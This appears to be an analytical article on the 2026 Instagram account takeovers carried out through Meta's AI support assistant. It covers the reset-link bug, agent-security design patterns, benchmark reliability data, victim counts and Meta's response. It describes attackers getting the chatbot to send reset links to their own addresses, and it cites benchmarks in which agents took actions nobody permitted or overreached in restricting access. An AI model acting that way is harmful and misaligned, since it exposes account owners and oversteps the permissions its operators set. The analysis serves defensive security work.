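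Still, the imaginary form understates the chatbot's role. Instagram already had a recovery route through "Forgot password". Nothing in Meta's letter suggests that this route had the bug, and disabling the AI tool took the faulty code out of use. Meta seems to have created or opened a new route for the chatbot that lacked a protection the old one had.

The chat interface may also have made the danger harder to notice. An engineer reviewing a form with a box for "email address to send the link to" would probably ask why a stranger gets to choose the address. In a chat, the address is just part of a message, so it is less obvious what the system does with it. Nobody has shown that Meta's reviewers missed the problem for this reason, but the chatbot could have contributed to the failure in this way even if the model never made a mistake.

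### The same facts, a different culprit

Meta's explanation and the excessive power explanation are largely compatible. Steve Giguere of the security company Check Point gave a version that both sides could nearly accept in *Błąd w konstrukcji Meta AI pozwolił cyberprzestępcom przejąć dziesiątki kont*, an article on the Polish news site XYZ. He said the AI seemed able to start sensitive recovery steps without enough independent verification, so the failure may have been in the process rather than the model. In his view, the AI had not necessarily ignored its instructions or been fooled by a clever message.

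The two explanations, a bug and excessive power, largely overlap because a program's power depends on what the code around it allows. The bug let HTS send a reset link for someone else's account to whoever asked. A working check would have limited it to addresses that the account's owner had already registered.

The explanations differ over who made the mistake. If this was a coding error, responsibility falls mainly on the people who wrote, reviewed and tested the code, and the remedy is to fix it and relaunch the tool. Meta planned to do that and to review similar recovery processes on its other platforms. If the tool had too much power by design, responsibility falls on whoever decided that a single comparison of email addresses was enough to protect an account from strangers.

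Large software systems always contain bugs, so a design is poor if a single bug can give away thousands of accounts. A waiting period and a warning to the owner, like those Büttner and colleagues found at Google, would have given many Instagram account holders time to object even with the check broken. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list, argues that people securing AI must assume it "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and limit what it can reach. The same reasoning applies to the ordinary code behind the AI.

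Meta could correctly point out that every recovery system depends on some check working, and that a similar bug in the ordinary form would have done as much damage. This is a reason to have several barriers in both the form and the assistant.

Stone said that the AI agent was not the cause. Meta built the agent, the back end and the connection between them, so his statement does not shift any responsibility outside the company.

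Orosz suggests that AI was involved in another way. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *Slow down to speed up*, he reports that Meta engineers blamed code that AI had both written and reviewed, along with layoffs and the forced transfer of safety staff to labelling AI training data. HWSW adds that Meta moved 45% of Instagram's security team to such work, which left too few people to monitor the running service. Stone's statement is compatible with all of this because he was talking about the support agent, not how Meta's engineers write code.

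But both articles rely on Orosz, who relies on unnamed employees at a company where morale was low. Neither article identifies the change that introduced the bug. The layoffs cannot have caused it, because HWSW puts them at the end of May and the Maine Attorney General lists 17 April as the date of the breach. The earlier transfers might have contributed to the bug or delayed its discovery.

### The records that would settle it

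Meta has the evidence needed to settle most of this, but its public statements do not include it. The tool's logs would be the most useful, since they should show the requests the chatbot sent to the back end, the addresses it passed on and the back end's responses. They would show whether the system ever added attackers' addresses to accounts and whether attackers had to try several wordings. The model's instructions would show whether it was supposed to refuse such requests.

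The history of the code path would be better evidence of responsibility. Software companies normally keep a dated record of each change to their code, with the names of those who wrote and approved it. Meta's description of the failure as a bug is fair if the check once worked and a later change broke it. If nobody ever wrote the check, the failure looks more like a decision to launch without it. The record might also show whether Orosz's sources were right about code that no human had read.

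The history could also show that the code was safe until Meta connected the chatbot to it. Other programs may always have compared the addresses before calling this code to send a link, so it didn't need to check them again. In that case, correct code would have become wrong when a new program gained access to it, almost exactly as in Hardy's story.

A technical post-mortem, the report engineers write after a serious failure, would normally explain why testing did not find the fault. Meta's pre-launch design documents would show whether anyone had asked what would happen if the address check failed, and who decided to go ahead.

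## Could a more careful chatbot have refused?

Meta repaired its address check. Malwarebytes faulted the chatbot for being unable to verify an owner, which suggests a different remedy, a model careful enough to refuse thieves.

A more careful chatbot would need access to the address on file and would have to refuse any other, every time, even when the user tries to get around the rule. Nobody has published tests of Instagram's tool, but researchers have measured how reliably language models follow rules in customer service.

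### How well models follow customer service rules

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that many researchers now use. In each task, one language model plays a customer who wants something, such as a different flight, and another acts as the company's agent. The agent talks to the customer, uses software tools to look up and change records, and has to follow the company's written policy. It passes if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the customer has received all the information they asked for. The original test has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which also argues that simulated customers are unreliable stand-ins for real ones.

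In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o passed fewer than half of the tasks. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a corrected Japanese version, running each task three times. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed 90.7% of the airline trials and 84.5% of the retail trials. It also passed 99.4% of the trials in telecom, a later addition in which the agent helps customers fix mobile phone problems.

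Yano and colleagues also found that about 10% of the original airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the customer's instructions did not specify which of several payment cards to use, so the agent had to guess. With GLM-5.2, one of the best open-weight models, as the agent, 63 of 342 retail trials failed. A second model reviewed those failures and attributed 36 to the simulated customer and only 23 to the agent.

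Scores are much lower when the agent has to find the rules first. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 banking tasks in which the agent must search 698 documents for the bank's policies and for some of the tools it needs. The average task depends on about 19 of them. The best model in March 2026 passed 25.5% of the tasks on a single try. When the researchers gave the agents the right documents, the best score was still 39.7%, so poor searching explains only part of the difficulty.

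Models have improved since then. Qwen3.8 Max leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a running leaderboard for this test, with 51.3%. Sierra, which developed the test, reports in its 2026 update, *τ-knowledge*, that many models carried out the right actions and then added others without the customer's permission, such as filing a fraud dispute for someone who had only asked for a replacement card. This mistake matters for any agent with power over accounts.

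In September 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the banking test in its overall index with AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 business workflows in areas such as finance, sales and support. An agent scores zero on a workflow if it breaks a guardrail, a limit on what it may do. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fully completed 41.6% of the workflows without a violation, and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 32.1%. The models failed the rest either by leaving work unfinished or by breaking a guardrail, so these figures don't measure how often they did something forbidden.

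None of these scores measures how often a model would give an account to an impostor. But the best models still make mistakes in a noticeable share of ordinary cases, where most customers are not trying to deceive them.

### Private information

A chatbot that checked ownership by itself would need access to the registered email address while talking to someone who might be a thief. It would have to compare that address correctly and keep it secret.

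Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025), in *CRMArena-Pro*, tested this kind of discretion at the software company Salesforce. They filled two simulated companies' databases with invented records and wrote 4,280 queries, 3,800 of which cover 19 ordinary business tasks. The best model succeeded at about 58% of those tasks when the query contained everything it needed, and about 35% when it had to ask follow-up questions.

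The other 480 queries ask for information that the agent should withhold, such as another customer's phone number or unpublished prices. The researchers used GPT-4o to judge whether the agent refused. With standard instructions, which did not mention protecting confidential information, no model refused more than 3% of the time. When the researchers added a rule to protect it, GPT-4o mini refused 62.9% of the time, the best result, but only 47.9% in longer conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 24.2% of the time, and its success rate on two customer-facing tasks fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. A few other models did slightly better at the tasks with the new rule.

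These models are now old. In four scenarios from *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), three newer models revealed protected data in at most three of 15 attempts.

*ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents in simulated workspaces, describes a failure closer to the one at Instagram. When a task involved forwarding a confidential email, agents removed the budget figures but still sent the message to outsiders. They showed awareness of sensitive data "but not of recipient authorization", meaning whether the recipient was entitled to the message. That is also the check a password reset link needs, because its safety depends on who receives it.

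*ClawsBench* also shows that too much caution can cause problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly locked four sensitive files, but it also cut off public access to a draft blog post, even though the draft stated that the company was sharing it for feedback. More capable models overreached in this way more often.

### Why retries matter

An honest customer usually needs one correct answer from a company's agent, but the company needs the agent to be right every time because a single mistake is enough for an attacker.

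Yao and colleagues introduced a measure that reflects the company's problem. Pass^k is the chance that an agent completes the same task in all of k separate trials. In the retail tasks, GPT-4o's score over eight trials was below 25%.

Suppose a chatbot wrongly approves a thief's request with probability q, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it refuses n attempts in a row is (1 − q)^n, so the chance that it wrongly approves at least one is 1 − (1 − q)^n. If q is 1% and the thief tries 100 times, the chance is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

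| Chance of a wrong approval per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

According to the dates that the Maine Attorney General lists, 44 days passed before Meta discovered the breach. A thief could have made 100 attempts in that time by making fewer than three a day.

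Benchmark scores can't go directly into this formula, because most failed tasks are not wrong approvals. But a high average can still be misleading. If a model succeeded 99.4% of the time, as Claude Fable 5 did in telecom, and every failure gave away an account, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not fully independent, either. Sierra reports that GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of the banking tasks on one try and 20.6% on every one of four tries. If every task had the same 37.4% chance each time, the second figure would be about 2%. The model must therefore pass some tasks almost every time and almost always fail others.

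An attacker may gain almost nothing by repeating a request the chatbot has refused, so the formula overstates the danger from someone who never changes approach. But once somebody finds a request that works, it may keep working for everyone who learns of it. The average rate of wrong approvals is then a poor guide to how many accounts are at risk.

A service can limit how often anyone may try to recover a particular account. If the chatbot wrongly approves 1% of attempts, a thief allowed five attempts has just under a 5% chance of getting the account. The limit helps protect the owner of one especially valuable username, but it is less useful against thieves who will take any account they can sell. If they try 1,000 accounts once each, they can expect to get about ten.

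Testers would also struggle to confirm that a chatbot's error rate is low enough. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, they would need about 300 independent trials with no wrong approvals, and the trials would have to resemble real attacks.

### One request, handled in two ways

Suppose Anna's Instagram account has her email address on file. Ben wants her username and asks the support tool to send a reset link for her account to his own address.

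Suppose first that Meta leaves the check to the model. The model is instructed to send links only to the registered address, which it can look up. When Ben asks for a link to Anna's account, the model compares the address he gives with hers. Usually it detects the difference and refuses. Occasionally it misreads the record, or accepts Ben's explanation for the difference, and calls the reset tool with Anna's username and Ben's address. The tool relies on the model's decision and sends the link. If the model refuses, Ben can try again the next day.

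If the check is in the tool, the conversation can go as before, and the model may still treat Ben as the account's owner and call the tool with the same username and address. But the tool looks up Anna's address, finds that it doesn't match and returns an error, so Ben gets no link. The tool receives only a username and an address, so nothing else Ben writes in the chat can affect the result, however many times he tries. The model never needs to see Anna's address, so it can't reveal it.

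The repair that Meta has promised works this way: the system will check the address "before any password reset is initiated".

Fixed code, by contrast, can be wrong every time when it is broken, which seems to be what happened at Instagram. But a consistent fault is also much easier to find. If the bug worked as Meta describes, an engineer could have exposed it with a single test request that used the wrong address.

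### Limits outside the model

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" in a December 2025 post for the centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C argues that programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy but can't fully repair a language model, because it does not separate instructions from the other text it reads. Developers can only reduce the risk and limit the damage, so a language model may be a poor fit for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

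David C therefore recommends focusing on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that always gives the same answer to the same input. Designers should assume that an attacker who controls the model can do anything the model's tools allow.

That assumption gives a simple way to judge a recovery tool. If an attacker has direct access to a tool that can send reset links to any address, every account without two-factor authentication is in danger. If the tool can send links only to the account's registered address, the attacker can do little more than fill people's inboxes with unrequested emails, like those Instagram users received in January 2026.

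*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action. The paper describes six ways to build agents that follow this principle and applies them to ten examples, including a furniture shop's customer service chatbot.

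Four of the six mainly protect an agent from hostile text in documents, emails or other material it reads while working for an honest user. At Instagram the hostile text came from the user. For the furniture shop, the researchers suggest the other two:

- In the action-selector pattern, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions. A customer who asks about a password, for example, gets a referral to the page where customers change passwords.
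- In the context-minimization pattern, the system deletes the customer's message once the model has turned it into a request. The message then can't influence how the model presents the result.

Restricting the chatbot to a fixed list of actions, or deleting the message afterwards, would not necessarily have protected the Instagram accounts. An action on the list can contain blanks for the model to fill in, such as the address in "send a reset link to this address". A chatbot that could do nothing else could still have given accounts away, and deleting the message would not have recalled a link that had already been sent.

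The furniture shop example is more useful on permissions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a customer might get a badly built chatbot to return somebody else's order. They suggest that the shop ask for the customer's login details when the chatbot tries to act, or block the chatbot from other customers' data for the whole session. The chatbot then has the customer's permissions instead of its own. David C relays a short version of this idea from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) also warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions an agent may take, and tells security teams to verify whom the agent is acting for.

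Under this rule, the support tool would have only a stranger's privileges when helping someone locked out of Instagram. A stranger can already ask Instagram to send a reset link to the address on file, so the tool could safely do that too, but it could not send the link to a new address.

If a service lets people add a new address during recovery, it can first require confirmation through a contact it already has, such as a code sent to the registered phone. It can also delay the change and notify the owner, as Google did in the test by Büttner and colleagues. The delay can protect the owner even if the service misjudges the request, but only if the owner sees the notice. It also hurts owners whose accounts a thief is already using, since the thief can keep posting while they wait.

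David C's last recommendation is to monitor failed tool calls, because attackers will probably need several tries to succeed. A working address check would also have helped with this, because every mismatched address would have produced an error, and a sudden rise in errors might have alerted Meta's staff. Without the check, the thieves' requests would have looked like successful recoveries.

### Meta's Rule of Two

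Meta had published its own advice on the subject. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) appeared on 31 October, about five weeks before the company announced that it was testing an AI support assistant. The rule concerns three properties that an agent may have:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

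Meta says an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, through a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

Meta has not said how it applied the rule to HTS, the exploited recovery tool. The analysis below is based on Meta's letter to Nebraska.

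HTS had property A because it took messages from people who had not logged in, and property C because it could send a reset link to an outside mailbox. Property B is slightly less certain, since Meta has not said what account data the model could read. But the rule also covers access to sensitive systems, and a system that can reset someone's password surely counts. HTS therefore had all three properties and needed supervision under the rule.

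Meta could answer that it had provided a reliable means of validation, since an email address check is one when it works and the rule does not require human approval. The design would then have complied with the rule, and the failure would be a bug in the check. But the check was the only known safeguard against a stranger getting a reset link by messaging the assistant.

Meta could also have removed one of the properties. Removing A is not realistic, because a locked-out user is someone the service has not identified. Without B, the assistant could explain the recovery process but not carry it out. Restricting C is the most practical choice. In one of Meta's examples, an email assistant can write only to trusted recipients unless a person has approved the draft. For HTS, the only trusted recipient would be an address already on the account.

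The rule defends against prompt injection, which the attackers probably did not need at Instagram. Meta says the rule supplements older principles, such as giving a program no more access than it needs, and is not enough on its own to protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that human approval can also fail, because tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions.

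### Owners who have lost every contact

All these safeguards work best for owners who can still open a registered mailbox or answer a registered phone. If Anna loses access to both, the tool will reject her request to use a new address just as it rejects Ben's, because its code allows no exceptions.

That is a serious objection, because people in this position need support most. The March 2024 letter from state attorneys general, published by their national association (NAAG, 2024), quotes the owner of a blocked Instagram business account. The owner had put "time, money and soul" into the account and wrote that every attempt to reach Meta had failed. The complaint does not mention a lost email address, but it shows how much someone can lose when a service offers no way to appeal.

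A strict check also makes the AI tool less useful. People who can still open their old mailbox can usually reset their password with the ordinary "Forgot password" form. A chatbot can explain the steps in more languages and at any hour, but if it may only send a link to the same address, it can't do much more for them than the form can. It could help people who have lost access to that mailbox the most, but they can't pass the check.

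To let those owners back in, a service has to accept other evidence, such as a selfie video or a familiar device, and a person or a program has to judge whether it is good enough. A language model could collect the evidence and look for inconsistencies. It would be safer if the model could refuse or delay a recovery but not approve one, because its mistakes could then lock out an honest owner for longer but could not give the account to a thief. Given the overreach in *ClawsBench*, some honest owners would probably have to wait.

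Somebody still has to give final approval. Any reviewer, human or AI, will sometimes be wrong, and thieves can retry at this step too. Limits on attempts, notices to every old contact and a waiting period would reduce the damage but not eliminate it, particularly for owners who can no longer read the notices.

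## How many accounts were taken, and over how long

Most news reports put the number of hijacked accounts at 20,225, the total in the Maine Attorney General's listing. Isaac and Tan reported a few days later that the flaw had affected about 34,000 accounts. The two figures measure different things, and neither is an exact count of hijacked accounts.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it counts |
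|---|---|---|
| 20,225 | Maine listing | All people affected |
| 30 | Maine listing | Maine residents among them |
| 37 | Meta's letter to Nebraska | Users there who were "potentially impacted" |
| About 34,000 | Internal documents, via Isaac and Tan | Accounts affected |
| About 20,000 | Internal documents, via Isaac and Tan | Accounts breached |
| More than 3,500 | Internal documents, via Isaac and Tan | Accounts whose usernames were taken over and changed |

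### What Meta counted

Meta told Nebraska that it counted 37 users who did not have 2FA turned on, whose password someone had reset through the support tool, and whose account an unauthorized party had "likely" got into. SecurityWeek describes the same conditions in its report on the Maine total.

Meta called its count an upper bound, because some of the people who got in may have been the real owners. If an owner had lost access to an old email account and entered a new address, the bug would have sent a reset link there, and that reset might look much like a theft in Meta's records. Meta has not said how it decided which logins were probably a stranger's, so there is no way to tell how many real owners the total includes.

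Several reports presented this maximum as a minimum: this week in security wrote that Meta had notified "at least 20,225 people", and The Decoder wrote that at least that many accounts were compromised. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) states without qualification that 20,225 accounts were hijacked.

The number is only a maximum for takeovers that meet Meta's conditions. It would not include an account taken before the period Meta investigated, or one that had 2FA. The number on Maine's form is also supposed to be of people, while Meta's records are presumably of accounts, and one person can own several.

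### Whether two-factor authentication held

Early coverage said that 2FA had not helped. Quartz (2026) reported that attackers could bypass it by having the chatbot change an account's email address. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* said the same and warned that users had no real way to protect their accounts until Meta fixed the flaw.

The better evidence suggests that the method did not work on accounts with 2FA. KrebsOnSecurity reports that the hackers who released the video on Telegram said it failed against every account with multi-factor authentication, the broader term for 2FA. This agrees with Meta's letter, and the hackers had little reason to understate what the method could do, since they were advertising it. KrebsOnSecurity concluded that even a code sent by text message, the weakest option Instagram offers, would probably have stopped the attack.

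Much of the disagreement probably comes from confusing password resets with logins. According to Engadget's correction, attackers did not get into the 2FA-protected accounts they targeted with resets. But an owner whose password suddenly changed might reasonably conclude that someone had got in.

Jane Manchun Wong said that the second account hackers took, after Meta had announced its fix, had 2FA turned on. Android Authority does not establish how they took it, and nobody has publicly explained it. They may have used an older method, so the case doesn't show that the support assistant method got past 2FA.

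Meta's total can't show whether 2FA protected accounts, because Meta defined the count to exclude accounts that had it. The evidence that 2FA worked comes from Meta's description of how the takeovers happened and from the hackers' admission. Those sources had opposite interests, and together they are fairly convincing.

### The other 14,000 accounts

Isaac and Tan's figures imply that the flaw affected about 14,000 accounts that nobody breached. Neither they nor Meta explains the gap, so what follows is inference.

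Two-factor authentication is the most likely explanation for the gap. If it explains the whole gap, about 41% of the affected accounts had it turned on. That rate is believable for companies, officials and people who know their username is valuable, but it seems high for ordinary users.

Other accounts may have been counted as affected but not breached because nobody opened the password link. In its 12 June notice to users, Meta said it had cancelled "any unused password links" created through the tool, which suggests that some were still outstanding when it shut the tool down. Meta may also have decided that real owners had requested some of the resets, and counted their accounts the same way.

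The figure of 20,000 breached accounts is almost certainly the 20,225 in Maine's listing, rounded. These should include the roughly 3,500 accounts whose usernames were changed, about one in six, since a thief normally has to get into an account to rename it. Owners recovering their own accounts would seldom rename them at the same time, so 3,500 is the closest thing to a minimum in the public figures. The true number of thefts is probably between 3,500 and 20,225, and Meta's use of the word "likely" suggests that it is much nearer the top.

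### A US or a worldwide total

ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) reports that all 20,225 people were in the United States. However, the field on Maine's form is labeled "total number of persons affected (including residents)," which doesn't specify whether the count is limited to the United States.

The state counts allow a rough test. The United States has about 340 million people, so if Maine and Nebraska are typical, their counts can be scaled up by population:

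| State | Users affected | Population | Users per million people | Implied US total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | 30 | 1.4 million | 21 | 7,300 |
| Nebraska | 37 | 2.0 million | 19 | 6,300 |
| Both | 67 | 3.4 million | 20 | 6,700 |

If all 20,225 people were American, the national rate would be about 59 per million, and we would expect about 83 victims in Maine and 119 in Nebraska. The two states' combined count was 67, and chance alone can't explain a shortfall that large. If victims were scattered at random across the country, a count of 67 would be compatible with a US total of roughly 5,200 to 8,500.

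The estimate based on Maine and Nebraska could be too low for several reasons. Thieves wanted short usernames and well-known accounts, whose owners may cluster in places like California and New York. Instagram is probably also less popular in states with older or more rural populations. Meta may not know which state every user lives in, and a user with no known state would be included in the total but not in any state's count. Still, the rest of the country would need about three times the rate in Maine and Nebraska to reach the total of 20,225.

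Meta first offered its help for logged-out users in the United States and Canada, which is some evidence that most of the accounts taken were American. If the exploited tool was still limited to those two countries, nearly all the victims should have lived there. But adding Canada's 40 million people at the same rate raises the estimate only to about 7,500. Either Meta had extended the tool by then, attackers could use it on accounts elsewhere, or Maine and Nebraska had unusually few victims for their populations.

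Isaac and Tan also give the internal total of 20,000 breached accounts without limiting it to any country. If that is Meta's full count, the matching figure reported in Maine must be too. On balance, 20,225 is probably the worldwide total. Perhaps 6,000 to 7,500 of those users were in the United States, though the American share could well be larger.

More state counts would help. ClaimDepot lists filings in Maine, California and Vermont, but gives no number of affected residents for the last two, and the user notice filed in California doesn't include one either. The list is also incomplete, since it omits Nebraska. Vermont is so small that its count would add little. California's would be much more informative because the state has about 39 million people. It would have had just under 800 victims at the rate in Maine and Nebraska, or about 2,300 at the national rate if every victim was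 American.

### When the takeovers began and ended

Published accounts start the story in March, in April or in May. Maine's listing and Meta's notice to users both give 17 April.

It is not quite clear what happened on 17 April. Help Net Security gives it as the possible date of the first unauthorized access. Pixel Envy's *Meta Says A.I.-assisted Account Hijackings Began in April* treats it as the date the vulnerability went live, less than a month after Meta launched the assistant. Meta's wording fits either reading. Maine's form has a field for the date the breach occurred, which slightly favours the first. Both would be true if thieves found the bug on the day it appeared.

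The March date comes from Telegram discussions that 404 Media found, which don't show that anyone had used the method yet. An anonymous commenter on KrebsOnSecurity's article described losing a prominent username "in a similar manner" three months earlier, which would also be about March. But nobody has checked the story, and the commenter may have lost the account in some other way. If thieves used this method before 17 April, Meta's total leaves out their victims.

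The text of Isaac and Tan's article, unlike its photo caption, says that hackers discovered the bug in May. If Meta's filing is right, the takeovers had already begun by then. May could be when one particular group learned of the method, perhaps the people who defaced the prominent accounts at the end of the month. The best available date for the start of the takeovers is 17 April, because it comes from Meta, which holds the records. They may have started earlier, since 17 April is only the earliest date Meta has confirmed.

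The end date is also in some doubt. Meta says it disabled the tool on 31 May, but complaints continued into June. *this week in security* says that hackers took over more accounts that week, after the announced fix.

Some users had probably lost their accounts earlier and been slow to notice, and others may have mistaken Meta's repairs for an attack. Android Authority reports that Andy Stone warned people they might receive password reset notifications or face security questions when they logged in. These could easily alarm someone who had just read about the takeovers. Neither explanation covers every complaint, and Wong's second account is again the hardest to explain.

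### About 450 accounts a day

The period from 17 April to 31 May is 45 days, counting both dates. If Meta's total is right, attackers took over about 450 accounts a day on average.

The takeovers were probably spread unevenly over the period. Few people are likely to have known the method at first, and word of it did not spread widely on Telegram until 31 May. Business Today's *Instagram sends urgent warnings to users after Meta AI hack attempts* (2026) dates the first complaints on Reddit and X to 30 and 31 May. The timing of both suggests that takeovers surged at the very end.

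However, complaints are a poor measure of takeovers, because publicity also prompts people to check their accounts and to connect an old loss with the news. Even if there was a surge and attackers took half of the accounts in the last two days, they would still have averaged about 235 a day over the previous 43 days. If they had averaged only ten a day before the surge, they would have had to take nearly 19,800 accounts in one weekend.

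A daily count from Meta would show which of these happened. It would also show how much of the harm came before the method was public, and so how much Meta could have prevented by noticing sooner.

### What the attackers could see

Someone who got into an account could see more than the public profile. Meta's letter lists these kinds of information:

- the owner's email address, phone number or both
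- date of birth
- photos, videos, stories and other posts
- direct messages
- account activity and past interactions
- the biography and profile photo
- connected accounts and linked services

In its notice to users, Meta said an attacker might also have got into a Facebook or Threads account connected to the Instagram one. It has not said how often this happened. The total of 20,225 covers Instagram users, so attackers may have reached more accounts across Meta's apps.

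ClaimDepot lists login credentials among the exposed information, but Meta does not. A reset replaces the old password without revealing it, so a thief would not have learned a password the owner also used on other sites.

Meta told Nebraska that it was "unaware of what, if any, personal information was accessed". That should not reassure anyone whose account was on the list, because it describes only what Meta knows. A thief may have copied all of an account's messages, or may never have opened them if they wanted only the username.

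The messages are probably the most sensitive item, and they also affect the people who wrote to the account owners. Meta's total includes those people only if they lost accounts of their own.

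## How Meta stopped the attacks and told those affected

Meta disabled the exploited tool on 31 May 2026, the day it discovered the attacks. Critics mostly accept that it acted quickly once it knew, but they complain about the six weeks before that day and how Meta treated account owners afterwards.

### Containment

Meta described its measures in its letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general. It disabled the tool, which took the faulty code out of use, so nobody could get new reset links through it. On the same day, it also cancelled the links already sent to thieves, which would otherwise still have worked.

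Neither step removed thieves who had already changed a password and logged in. Meta put every potentially affected account behind a security checkpoint, which blocked access until the user passed another identity check. It also told owners to set new passwords. Meta did not date the checkpoint in its letter, but according to The Next Web, Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told TechCrunch that the company secured the accounts on Monday 1 June. Some thieves may therefore have kept their access for a day after the tool closed.

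Meta promised Nebraska that it would fix the email check before relaunching the tool and review similar recovery processes on its other platforms. A few days later, Stone told Isaac and Tan that Meta had "addressed the underlying cause". Engineers may have repaired the check by then, or Stone may only have meant that the tool was off.

These measures protect an account, but not necessarily its username. If a thief renames a stolen account, another account can take the old username, so the owner may get back the photographs and followers but not the username. Meta has not said how many of the more than 3,500 owners who lost a username got it back.

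### Six weeks without an alarm

According to Meta's dates, the breach began 44 days before the company discovered it. If 404 Media's dating is right, hackers had been discussing the flaw on Telegram since March.

In Meta's defence, a company can't follow every hacker channel, and much of what people claim there is false. Nobody has publicly said they reported this bug to Meta before 31 May. But Meta's own records should have shown thousands of resets going to addresses the accounts had never used.

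Complaints from account owners could also have alerted Meta. People who lose an account usually try to tell the company, and a support worker who heard the same story several times in a week might have noticed a pattern. The pattern would have been easier to miss if the complaints went only to automated support. This is an inference, since Meta has not explained how it found the flaw or why it took so long.

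Critics also fault the testing before launch. Help Net Security contrasts the takeovers with Meta's statement in March that it was "rigorously testing each of these AI systems". In that sentence, Meta said its tests and safeguards were meant to ensure accuracy, consistency and protection against bias, but it did not mention abuse by people trying to steal accounts.

Muhammad Yahya Patel, an adviser at the security company Huntress, made a similar criticism in TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (2026). He thought the more significant issue was what the incident suggested about security reviews of AI tools before release. Patel thinks companies should ask at that stage what happens if an attacker targets the tool itself.

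One Meta employee later wrote to colleagues that attacks are "always adapting" and that "security testing is a continuous process", according to messages Isaac and Tan saw. That is true in general, but it is a poor excuse for this bug, which one test with a wrong address would have exposed.

### Reports of continuing attacks

The Next Web reported that complaints of lost accounts continued on Tuesday 2 June, a day after Stone said the issue "has already been fixed".

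The people who complained after the announced fix included Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher, and Esther Crawford, a product director at Meta, according to Android Authority. They are hard to dismiss as careless or inexperienced users, but neither is known to have seen the records that would show how the attackers got in. Claims on Telegram that the method still worked are weaker evidence, because people who trade in stolen handles have a reason to exaggerate what they can do.

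The flaw in the recovery tool probably did close on 31 May, though that does not explain every later loss. Meta's notice to users, dated 12 June, gives 31 May as the end of the flaw's effects. The complaints were public by then, and a false date would have exposed the company to more legal trouble, so it had a strong reason to check its claim before repeating it in formal documents.

Meta's announcements also blurred the difference between securing an account and returning it. Business Today quotes Stone saying that Meta had "already secured impacted accounts" and was "now working to restore access". An owner could therefore still be locked out of an account that Meta counted as secure, which to the owner would look much like an ongoing attack.

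### Trying to get an account back

Some owners recovered quickly. Wong regained access within minutes, according to TechRound's *Hackers Tricked Instagram’s AI To Leak Your Log In Details*.

Others had more trouble getting help. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Hijacked Instagram Accounts by Tricking Meta AI Support Chatbot* quotes a user on X who spent six hours looking for human support and got four broken links in a row from Meta's support AI. The user complained that "one AI stole it and another can't fix it". Victims also told 404 Media that they could not reach a human.

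These reports can't show how long a typical recovery took, because people who have a bad experience are more likely to post about it. Meta has not published that figure. Complaints about the lack of human help continued after the takeovers. In TechRadar's *‘It feels almost sick to me’*, Jasmine Ault describes losing 20 years of photographs and messages when Meta disabled her Facebook and Instagram accounts. Ault could reach only an AI chatbot, even after paying for faster service, and says Meta rejected her appeal within minutes.

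Ault's case suggests that users still had trouble reaching a person at Meta when automated support failed. It is not evidence about the June recovery effort, because nobody had hacked her accounts.

### What Meta told users

Meta gave account owners a warning first and an explanation later.

| Date in 2026 | Communication |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Stone writes on X that Meta has resolved the issue |
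| About 2 June | Instagram emails users about suspicious activity |
| 5 June | Meta explains the flaw to state attorneys general |
| 12 June | Date on Meta's notice to users |
| 19 June | Date of consumer notification in Maine's listing |

Instagram's early emails told users that it had seen activity suggesting their account "may have been compromised", that it had taken measures to secure the account, and that they needed to reset their password, as Business Today reports. The passages quoted in the press do not mention a fault in Meta's tool, so a user who read only those lines might reasonably have blamed a weak password or a fake login page.

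Users also had some reason to distrust the emails. In January, Instagram had told them to ignore password reset emails they had not requested. Now it was sending them an unexpected email about their password and asking them to act on it, while stolen accounts and reset links were all over the news.

Wong later told Business Insider that she was used to cyberattacks but would have appreciated "more clarity about this security incident earlier", according to TechRound. Stone would not tell TechCrunch how many accounts attackers had taken, but he denied that they had targeted world leaders' accounts, CPO Magazine reports. The total became public only through the filing in Maine.

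It is not clear exactly when Meta sent the formal notices. The Maine Attorney General lists 19 June, but Meta filed in Maine on 5 June, so the listed date was either planned or a later update. Meta may also have sent the notices in batches from 12 June. Some reports, including the one in this week in security, implied that the notices had already gone out when Meta filed. In its letter to Nebraska on 5 June, Meta wrote only that it intended to send them "as soon as practical".

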